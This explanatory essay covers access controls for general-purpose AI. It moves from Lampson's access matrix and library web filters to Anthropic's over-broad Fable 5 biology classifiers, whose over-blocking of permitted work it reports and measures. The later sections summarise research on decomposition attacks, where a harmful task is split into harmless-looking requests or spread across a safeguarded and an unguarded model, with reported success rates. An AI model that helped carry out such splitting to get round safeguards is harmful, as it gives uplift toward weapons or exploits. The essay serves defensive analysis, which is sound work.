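# Why topic-based access controls fail for general-purpose AI, and what replaces them

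## What access control means, and what a general-purpose model changes

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may do what on a system. An office network, for example, uses it to keep one employee out of another's files. AI companies also use the term for the rules that decide who may use a general-purpose model, and for what. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as tutoring, programming and laboratory planning, without being built for any one of them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes "a fundamental access-control problem" in such models, whose developers may want to offer some abilities to everyone and reserve others for authorised users. Older access-control methods do not carry over easily, because they rely on conditions that a general-purpose model does not meet.

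### Users, files and permissions

The usual way to picture access control is as a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called it the access matrix. It has a row for each user or running program (Lampson's word was "domain") and a column for each thing that needs protection (an "object"). Each cell lists the operations that this user may perform on that object. A small clinic with three members of staff and three files might have this one:

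| | Patient notes | Appointment book | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | owner, read, write | read | none |
| Receptionist | none | owner, read, write | read |
| Accountant | none | none | owner, read, write |

When the receptionist tries to open the patient notes, the part of the system that handles files checks the cell where the receptionist's row meets the notes' column, finds no "read", and refuses access. The doctor, as owner of the notes, can add entries to that column, for instance to let a visiting colleague read them. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so instead of storing the whole table, systems usually attach a list of permitted users to each file or a list of permitted files to each user.

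The scheme works because the files are separate and the clinic can name each one before the first request. Opening the invoices reveals nothing from the patient notes. The check also requires very little understanding, because the file handler only compares a name with a list, regardless of what the file contains or why the receptionist wants it. But the system must establish with certainty who is asking. Lampson showed how to do this with a message between two programs. If program number 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the sender's number to the front, and the sender cannot change it.

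Even here, the matrix does not restrict why someone reads a file. A doctor who is allowed to read the notes can read them out of curiosity about a neighbour. Clinics can accept this because the damage is limited to the files that doctor can open, and a log can record who opened them.

### What changes with a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model doesn't store information in separate columns, as a database can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the model as layers of simple connected units. Training on a very large body of examples adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The model's abilities in virology depend on the same weights that let it explain photosynthesis or draft a letter, so the provider has no separate virology item to lock.

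Training a separate model for each set of abilities would again give access control distinct resources to grant or deny. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "gold standard". A user without clearance for virology would talk to a model that had never seen the virology texts. But every additional set of abilities would need its own training run and its own model to maintain, which the paper judges prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

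Separate models would also not solve the harder problem that one ability serves many purposes. The knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the less familiar example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, depending on who uses it. A model that could not help with any dual-use requests would be of little use to a pharmacologist.

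The text of a request doesn't show the user's purpose either. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives this example: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker could all ask this in the same words. The user may add a reason, but the user writes that too, and an attacker can write a convincing one. In Lampson's example, the reason corresponds to the 31, 45 and 9, which the sender chooses, rather than the 6389, which the system guarantees.

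A model also differs from a file handler, which either opens a file or does not, because it composes each answer when asked and can give any level of detail. OpenAI notes in the safety documentation for its GPT-5 models that a request in biology or cybersecurity may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in enough detail to act on. A provider can therefore do more than allow or refuse a request, and has to decide at what level of detail an answer becomes dangerous.

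### Rules about the service, about content and about people

"Access control" covers three kinds of rule for AI models, and they draw on very different information.

A rule about the service determines who may use the model at all. For example, a school may block a chatbot on its network, or a provider may refuse connections from certain countries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts geographic restrictions among access controls in its report on safeguards. Such a rule applies before the user types anything, so it cannot take the request into account. If no other rule is in place, anyone who gets past this one can use all of the model's capabilities.

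A content rule decides which topics the model will deal with. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell note that a policy forbidding any text related to violence would also stop people from using the model to analyse or write fiction that contains violence. The provider examines the request, but only to determine its topic.

A rule about people bases a user's permissions on facts the provider has checked about that user, such as their employer or a biosafety certificate. This kind of rule is the closest to Lampson's matrix, because those facts come from outside the message.

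A category blocklist refuses everything classed under a listed topic or service, regardless of who asks or why. The criticism that access controls fail for general-purpose AI applies mainly to rules like this, which are based only on content or service. It also applies, though less strongly, to rules about people. A certificate can confirm its holder's training and employment, but the holder may still want the answer for a bad reason, just as a doctor may read a neighbour's medical notes.

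People use "access control" in narrower and wider senses. The Frontier Model Forum lists access control as one family of safeguards and puts topic filters in another, so by its definition a topic filter is not access control. People who ask whether access controls work mean the wider sense, which includes topic filters, since a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's request affects who gets what.

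### Safeguards and their errors

The mechanism that enforces a rule can sit inside the model or around it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, separates model-level from deployment-level measures. The developer builds model-level safeguards into the weights by choosing the training data (for example, leaving out virology papers) or by training the model's behaviour. Deployment-level safeguards are limits that whoever runs the model places around it, such as an identity check at sign-in.

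Developers can switch off model-level and deployment-level safeguards separately. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it gave outside testers one version without the biological filters around the model and another without biological safeguards at either level. The distinction matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, run and alter them, and decide which deployment-level safeguards to use, if any.

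Classifiers handle much of the access control around a model. A classifier is an automated system that reads a request or an answer and decides whether it falls in a restricted class. Anthropic uses small AI systems of this kind to catch restricted biology requests to its model Claude Fable 5. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks or flags. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" made the system switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier misses, such as a question about a step in weapons work that the user has worded as coursework.

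Providers may count false positives against a boundary they drew themselves. Anthropic includes dual-use research biology in the restricted class for Fable 5, and defines a false positive as a classifier firing on material outside that class. By that definition, blocking a genuine vaccine researcher's question about dual-use biology does not count as a false positive. A low published false positive rate therefore does not necessarily mean that few honest users are denied answers.

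A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its safeguards to allow what the provider wants to block. For example, a user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a play. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available means. Repeating a page from a standard textbook gives almost no uplift, but finding the mistake in a beginner's failed experiment may give a good deal. A provider needs some estimate of uplift to tell whether a block protects anyone.

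### The route of one request

Suppose the vaccine researcher asks Claude Opus 5.5, another of Anthropic's models, the question about viral surface proteins in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's help page for users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, explains much of how the question would be handled. The Frontier Model Forum describes further safeguards that a provider can add to this process.

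1. Long before the request, the developer has chosen the training data and trained the model's behaviour. These model-level safeguards sit in the weights, which every user of that model shares.
2. The researcher signs in. The provider now knows which account is asking, and it can check the country and look up whether the user has passed any verification. Rules about the service and about people act at this point.
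3. The software gathers everything that the model will read, which may include saved memory, attached files and web search results as well as the question. Anthropic's classifiers check all of it, so a paper that the researcher attached can trigger a block even where the typed words would not.
4. The model composes an answer. Its training may lead it to refuse or to keep to generalities. A provider can also run a probe, a simple classifier that looks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations.
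5. A classifier can read the answer as it appears and stop it partway.
6. If a classifier has flagged the request, the system may use a fallback, which means handing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For dual-use virology, Anthropic passes the request from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 and shows the user a notice. It blocks some other requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Businesses that build on the model through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves.
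7. After the answer, the provider can carry out usage monitoring, which means looking for misuse in patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts. OpenAI runs automated checks for its GPT-5.6 models that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Staff may review what such checks flag, and in severe cases the provider may go to the police.

The provider learns more as the request moves along this route. At sign-in it has an account and perhaps a credential. It has the text once the question arrives, and a history after weeks of use. But by the time a classifier stops an answer partway, the user may have read the first half, and monitoring after the event can only limit what that user does next. That is a reason to spread safeguards along the whole route, as OpenAI does. It argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, any of which a safeguard might interrupt.

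### What a provider has to decide, in order

The provider first writes a rule that states what it will refuse, to whom, and which harm it hopes to prevent. It then has to consider decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. If the provider judges each request alone, it may allow all of them.

Once the rule is settled, the provider chooses where to enforce it. Limits inside the model have to be set early because they depend on training, and a developer that plans to publish the weights must get them right before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall weights after that. Limits around the model are easier to revise. For example, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its Fable 5 biology classifier and retrained it within weeks.

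Both kinds of limit will stop some honest professionals. The provider can accommodate them through trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards or a more capable model, but it must decide what proof to require. Vetting cannot guarantee what people will do afterwards, so the provider also needs to monitor usage. Monitoring requires records, so the provider must decide how long to keep users' requests, who may read them and when to tell the police. Some business customers will ask for zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not keep their requests or the model's answers. The provider must then work out how much monitoring it can still do.

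Testing comes last, although a careful provider starts it before release and continues it afterwards. The testers try to get harmful requests through and count the harmless ones that the safeguards block. When a harmful request gets through, the provider has to judge how much uplift the model's response gave and which of the earlier decisions to change.

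## Writing the rule: why blocking topics stops the wrong people

The easiest rule to write is a category blocklist. American schools and libraries used web filters with rules like this long before chatbots, and in 2002 researchers measured how much useful material the filters blocked.

### Web filters and a chatbot ban

The Children's Internet Protection Act of December 2000 requires schools and libraries that receive federal funds to filter out obscene material, child pornography and whatever the local community considers harmful to minors. The Kaiser Family Foundation, which studies health policy, had researchers at the University of Michigan test six popular filtering programs to see whether they also blocked health information.

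PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that, at their least restrictive setting, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. At the intermediate setting, they blocked about 5% of health sites. At the most restrictive setting, they blocked 91% of pornographic sites and 24% of health sites. Going from the loosest setting to the tightest blocked 4 more of every 100 pornographic sites and about 23 more of every 100 health sites.

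The filters most often blocked legitimate pages on subjects close to the forbidden one. According to The Advocate's *Study* (2002), they blocked nearly 9% of sexual health sites at the loosest setting and about half at the tightest. Schwartz (2002), reporting for the New York Times, lists "safe sex", "abortion" and "jock itch" among the terms that tended to trigger them. The filters judged pages by their vocabulary, so they could block a page about a rash that had little in common with pornography except some words.

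The choice of setting made more difference than the choice of software. Yet InternetNews' *Study* reports that in a survey of 20 school districts and library systems, only one school used the least restrictive level. Paul Resnick, one of the researchers, wanted schools and libraries to choose their settings through a "public and open process". The foundation's own summary, KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), concludes that filters can block pornography without much harm to health research, as long as they aren't set to the maximum. So the test is evidence against strict topic rules more than against filtering in general.

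Two decades later, in January 2023, New York City's public schools blocked a whole service, ChatGPT, on their networks and devices, citing concerns about safety and accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). Other districts followed, according to Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023). The block applied equally to a pupil who wanted a finished essay and a teacher who wanted help with a lesson plan. However, a school could request access for its staff and students, as it could for YouTube or Netflix.

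The city lifted the ban on 18 May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, an essay published that day, schools chancellor David Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He described a Queens middle school where teachers used AI to plan lessons and grade papers, and where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were right. That exercise addresses the worry about accuracy more directly than a block does. Banks gives no figures on cheating or errors during the ban, so its reversal is weak evidence about whether it met its aims, and better evidence of what the city found it was giving up.

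Better software could learn to tell health pages from pornographic ones because the pages differ. But an honest dual-use request and a malicious one can be the same sentence, so even perfect software may be unable to distinguish them.

### The least that a text-only rule can cost

If a rule uses only the text of the earlier question about viral surface proteins, it has to treat the student, the vaccine researcher and the attacker alike. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send this question are malicious. Answering a malicious person does harm *H* on average, including cases where the plan fails. Refusing an honest person does harm *B*, through lost time or poorer work.

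If the provider answers everyone, the average cost per request is *pH*. If it blocks everyone, the average cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. It could also block at random, refusing a fraction *q* of the requests:

average cost = (1 − *q*)*pH* + *q*(1 − *p*)*B*

This is a weighted average of the other two losses, so it can't be less than the smaller of them. The lowest average loss a text-only rule can achieve is therefore the smaller of *pH* and (1 − *p*)*B*.

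In an invented example, one sender in a thousand is malicious (*p* = 0.001), the harm is $1,000,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $100. Answering everyone costs an average of 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 per request, while blocking everyone costs 0.999 × $100 = $99.90. Blocking is the right choice because it costs about a tenth as much, but honest users bear all of that cost, since the rule turns away 999 of them to stop one attacker.

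A more accurate classifier would not help here. The provider can get below $99.90 only with information from outside the message, such as who the sender is or what else the account has asked.

The two options cost the same when *p* equals *B*/(*B* + *H*), which is about 1 in 10,000 with these numbers. If the harm were a billion dollars instead of a million, blocking would be right even with one attacker among ten million senders. A provider that fears a catastrophe can therefore justify blocking almost any wording that an attacker might use, as long as the answer would help the attacker. *H* should include only the harm that comes from uplift, so when the uplift is close to zero, blocking prevents almost no harm.

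A topic contains many different wordings, and a rule for the whole topic usually costs far more than it has to. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000 biology requests. Of these, 900 are everyday questions about symptoms or homework, all from honest people. The other 100 are dual-use, and one of those comes from an attacker. With the same costs as before, the totals are:

| Rule | Harm done by the attacker | Cost to honest users |
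|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Block all biology | $0 | $99,900 |
| Block only dual-use biology | $0 | $9,900 |
| Block only the attacker | $0 | $0 |

A good classifier can take the provider from the second row to the third, because everyday questions and dual-use ones differ in their text. It can't get the provider to the fourth row, which would require knowing which of 100 similar requests came from the attacker.

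The third row also holds only if the narrower classifier misses nothing. Narrowing the block saves honest users $90,000, but the attacker's request carries an expected harm of $1,000,000. If the narrower rule gave the attacker a 9% chance of getting through, the added expected harm would cancel the saving. A provider that reports only how many fewer honest users it blocks therefore leaves out the harm from attackers who get through.

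Attackers also react to the rule. A student who gets a refusal may give up, but someone who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to reword the request until it passes. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Once a provider allows a class of requests, it should expect the share of attackers in that class to rise. That is an argument for also refusing some requests close to the dangerous material, although doing so blocks some honest users.

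With a fallback, an honest user whose request is blocked still gets an answer from a weaker model. If that answer leaves the user only $20 worse off and is of no use to an attacker, blocking all 1,000 requests costs about $20,000 instead of $99,900. The break-even point also falls to about one attacker in 50,000 senders, which gives the provider a reason to block more.

### Why Claude Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

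Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved organisations as Mythos 5. Anthropic routed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who might want help with very risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

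Anthropic described a test that illustrates the second point. It used adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's strongest models did better than sophisticated AI systems dedicated to proteins, despite having no training for this task. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The test is indirect evidence of danger, since Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this context.

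The company's wider assessments were more worrying. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one.

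Anthropic knew the block was too wide. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, described the launch as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to fall back to Opus over time. It said in its announcement that the safeguards on all topics combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

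An average like that can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If only 2% of sessions involved biology, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate could still be well under 5%. Someone using Fable 5 for programming might never notice the biology classifier, while a student revising for a biology exam might be interrupted repeatedly.

Users did complain. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that went to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that harmless requests stopped some sessions mid-task. These anecdotes can't show how often this happened. Anthropic's own figures from August give a better idea.

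### The August rewrite

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and describing harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. They had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it.

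Anthropic explains the change with a picture of four bands of content, in order: clearly harmful material, dual-use material, a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless but that the classifier still blocks, and clearly harmless material. The launch version had a very wide margin. The August version has a narrower one and still blocks the first two bands. In the worked example's table, this is a move from the second row towards the third.

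According to Anthropic, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. If people kept asking the same questions, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that used to go to a weaker model were ones Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. People could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare professionals could use it for more of their clinical work.

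Anthropic later described the 85% more narrowly. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the new safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The total number of blocked requests could have fallen much less if most of them came from professional researchers, so anyone who quotes the figure should say which requests it covers.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, and now went to a newer fallback model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development. Better wording of the rule can't fix this, because a rule that permits projects like live vaccines also permits the dangerous work they start with. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a request for help growing it may come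 from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who wants the pathogen itself. The snake-venom work behind captopril presents the same difficulty.

In the August announcement, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for false negatives. The system card that followed on 1 September has sections on how much harmful cybersecurity work the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for the biology classifier. Outsiders can see that honest users gained from the rewrite, but not whether attackers gained too. In the worked example, a 9% chance of a miss was enough to undo the benefit.

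### What over-blocking costs in ordinary work

Counting fallbacks shows how often a safeguard interferes, but not how much worse it makes the user's result. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives a better measure of that, because the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. When Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened, an Opus model finished the task, so the gap of 5.1 points is what remained even with the fallback model's work included.

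In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. Anthropic says only that the interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. Chance may account for some of the difference. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but it reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on a related test of scientific tasks. The direction of the result is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

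A fallback can also leave people unsure which model they have used. When independent evaluators tested Fable 5 in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, the tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that, to measure Fable 5's performance, evaluators had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus had answered.

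The classifiers around the model seem to cause more of the problem than the model's own training. Anthropic reports that in its tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But the model also gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. A provider that removed the classifiers and relied on the model's judgement would spare honest users a good deal of trouble but would lose some protection.

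Providers sometimes reduce over-blocking by changing what they restrict. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced that its cybersecurity safeguards would produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the improvement came from a decision to let the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. That may well be a better rule, but changing the rule is different from making a classifier more accurate, and the 60% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

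### What the broad block bought

The best argument for the launch block is that Anthropic did not yet have a precise biology classifier, so the alternative to a broad one was delay. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. That would have kept the model from every user, including the programmers and analysts whose sessions the safeguards hardly affected. The block mainly restricted people with questions about biology, and they could still use the model for everything else.

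The dates are consistent with this. The August rewrite came a little over eight weeks after the launch, although paddo recalls that an export ban kept Fable 5 offline until July. Having the model in use may also have sped up the rewrite, since real complaints show where a classifier goes wrong. But the estimate of weeks or months comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to launch early, and nobody outside the company can check how soon a narrower classifier would have been ready.

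The provider can also correct only one of the two possible mistakes later. A student who got a poor answer in June could ask again in August, but if an attacker had received real help with a pathogen, no later change to the classifier would have taken it back. When a provider doesn't yet know how dangerous a new model is, starting with a wide block and narrowing it is safer than the reverse.

This argument supports a broad block only as a temporary measure that the provider later narrows. New York's schools took about four months to lift their ban. The library filters had a setting that kept most of the benefit and did a small fraction of the harm, but hardly any of the schools and libraries in the survey used it. People who set a rule may hear quickly about harmful material that gets through but never hear from the teenager who couldn't find a page about contraception.

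### What Fable 5.2 changed

Anthropic narrowed the block again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in early testing across the Claude website and two other Anthropic products, the new model's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

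Together with the August rewrite, this would reduce biology blocks to roughly a tenth of their level at launch. An 85% cut leaves 15 of every 100, and a further 40% cut leaves 9. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may have measured the two changes on different mixes of requests, and its September wording suggests the 85% cut applied only to basic questions. Pogorelec also reports the company's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before, but gives no rate of missed requests to support it.

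Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research requests and passes them to Opus 5, so a vaccine researcher usually can't get an answer from Anthropic's best public model, though a student with a homework question now usually can. For such cases, Anthropic has begun to base access on who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

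## Why requests that each look harmless can add up to harm

A filter can classify every request correctly and still let an attacker through. The rules discussed so far block requests that belong to a restricted class, but an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that don't. Hackers used this technique, called decomposition, in a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The attacker combines the answers elsewhere, so the harmful combination never passes through the filter.

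People who publish medical records face a similar problem. A clinic can delete its patients' names, but a birth date, a postcode and an occupation may together match only one person. Checking each column separately can't show that the table is safe to publish. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws this comparison with privacy research and argues that AI safety must also move from judging single items to judging what someone can infer from all of them.

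### Why checking answers one at a time can't guarantee safety

The basic argument comes from an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which describes a filter as a function that takes one piece of text. The filter passes permitted text unchanged and replaces anything else with a refusal. Suppose someone knows how to assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces and asks for each piece in a fresh conversation. The filter passes each one, correctly by its own rule, because it has no record of the other pieces or of the plan for combining them.

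A provider cannot rule out every harmful combination by shrinking the set of permitted outputs, because any text can be assembled from letters, and a useful model has to be able to produce letters. But a user who could assemble the forbidden text letter by letter would already know it, so the model would have given no uplift. Combining permitted outputs is only a practical concern if the attacker learns something new from the pieces.

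The 2023 paper also contains two proofs that are more ambitious. One uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can predict every program's behaviour from its description. A filter therefore can't sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. Strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, a limitation stated in the paper. In the other proof, the user has the model encode its answer, so a filter without the key can't tell forbidden text from harmless text. This works only if the model applies the code reliably and the filter judges only the output.

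The argument about combinations does not depend on either proof. It holds whenever permitted answers are together enough to do harm, an attacker can collect and combine them, and the filter judges each answer separately.

### Measuring what leaks

The 2024 paper measures how much an attacker learns. Take a multiple-choice question whose answer the provider wants to withhold. Let *p*₀ be the attacker's confidence in the right answer before talking to the model, and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is:

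leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The logarithm measures the proportional rise in confidence. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this on biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged when they were asked directly. A small model, acting as the attacker, wrote sub-questions, sent them to a larger model behind the filter, and used the replies to answer the original question. For comparison, the same small model ran an automated jailbreak that kept rewording its request to get the forbidden answer itself. With a Mistral model as the attacker, leakage in biology averaged 0.95 from splitting the question and 0.43 from the jailbreak. An attacker who starts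 from a one-in-four guess would reach about 81% confidence with a leakage of 0.95 and about 55% with 0.43. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry, this attacker's advantage from splitting was small enough to be due to chance.

To guarantee safety, the provider has to cap the leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. The paper describes a simple mechanism that meets such a cap by giving the real answer with probability *t* and a blank otherwise:

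*t* = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak)

Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 1.0, and the provider will tolerate a total of 0.1 over ten independent questions. Each answer may then leak only 0.01, so the provider gives a real answer one time in a hundred. (If each answer were allowed to leak more than 1.0, the provider could always answer.) Honest users get a hundredth of the usefulness because the mechanism applies the same restriction to them as to the attacker. A different mechanism could do better, but the paper also proves a limit on how much an honest user can learn under any mechanism that meets the cap. The limit is tight when the honest user and the attacker want to know the same thing.

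### Which assumptions the trade-off needs

The proof assumes that the provider has a complete list of the harmful questions and their answers. No real provider has one. This makes the provider's task harder, so the conclusion still holds.

The proof also requires the cap to hold in the worst case, for the best-placed attacker asking the most revealing questions, and this requirement matters much more. A provider that only wants to keep the expected harm below the benefit lost through refusals, as in the earlier calculation with *p*, *H* and *B*, can answer many more requests. The trade-off remains, but it may be mild, and it mainly affects people whose work overlaps with the attacker's. A pupil who asks about photosynthesis need not lose anything, since the provider can leave such questions out of the mechanism. The paper's conclusion that proper defences "will inevitably sacrifice utility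 for benign users" is therefore convincing for virologists but much less so for most other people.

Finally, the bound for *k* answers assumes that the provider treats every conversation separately. A provider that remembered past conversations could answer the early questions in full and stop only when the answers given to one person came close to completing something harmful. A researcher who needed only one part would then lose nothing. The 2023 paper did not analyze methods that use the whole history, though Glukhov and colleagues predicted that splitting a request into parts would still get past them. Later experiments only partly support this prediction.

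### A capable model and an unguarded one

The attacker can get different parts from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks combine a difficult, harmless part with an easy, harmful one. A capable model with safeguards will do the difficult part, and a weak model without them will do the rest.

One of their tests had 300 tasks that each required a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, refused and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 2%, or 3% when it worked in two steps. Opus did write secure versions of the programs, which its developer would not have wanted it to refuse. When Llama then added the flaws, the two models succeeded 43% of the time. Working in two steps had hardly helped Llama alone, so the gain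 came from combining the models.

Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, scored 25% alone and 31% with Opus, while the smaller Llama 2 13B scored only 4% even with Opus. The weak model has to be good enough to use Opus's output. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones refuse more reliably. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, and the best jailbreak raised this to 19%. A small open-weight model got 45% right by splitting the questions into sub-questions for GPT-5 and combining the replies, and 51% after being trained to split questions.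 GPT-5 answered about 48% of the sub-questions.

GPT-5's 1.3% is a misleading baseline because it scored below chance by refusing. The small model alone did about as well as random guessing, so the uplift is the gap between guessing and 51%. Splitting wasn't always the best attack. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 82%, while a jailbreak reached 89%. Splitting had the clearest advantage on the model that refused most firmly, so better refusals push attackers towards it.

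By 2026 the experiments had moved from questions to whole tasks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave hard cybersecurity exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Working alone with a standard set-up, it solved none of them. It solved 37% to 40% when it directed several GPT-5.2 agents, each given only a narrow piece of ordinary-looking engineering work.

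### What makes a task hard to split

An attacker needs to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. This was a serious obstacle in 2023, but the gpt-oss result suggests it is now a smaller one, because a model that can't do a task may still be able to plan it.

Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests does not guarantee a working result. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, had a local model split 491 programming tasks that commercial models refused outright. The local model produced a well-formed plan every time, but only 262 of the plans (53%) led to a working result. In the others, the parts or their assembly failed. The researchers sent each request only once, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Success may be harder in laboratory work, because a programmer can test a part within seconds, while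 someone in a laboratory may not find out for weeks which step was wrong.

Splitting a request also loses information. In 2025 tests, Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question gave worse results than asking it directly when the model was willing to answer it. A good refusal system that forces attackers to split their requests therefore makes their results less accurate, even when it doesn't stop them.

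Some parts of a harmful task are also hard to disguise. GPT-5 left about half of the biology sub-questions unanswered, although the small model had written them to look harmless. Wybitul proposes refusing dual-use requests by default, which would stop more of the parts, but concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that legitimate work needs. In those cases, the provider has to look at the requests together.

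### Monitors that read the whole conversation

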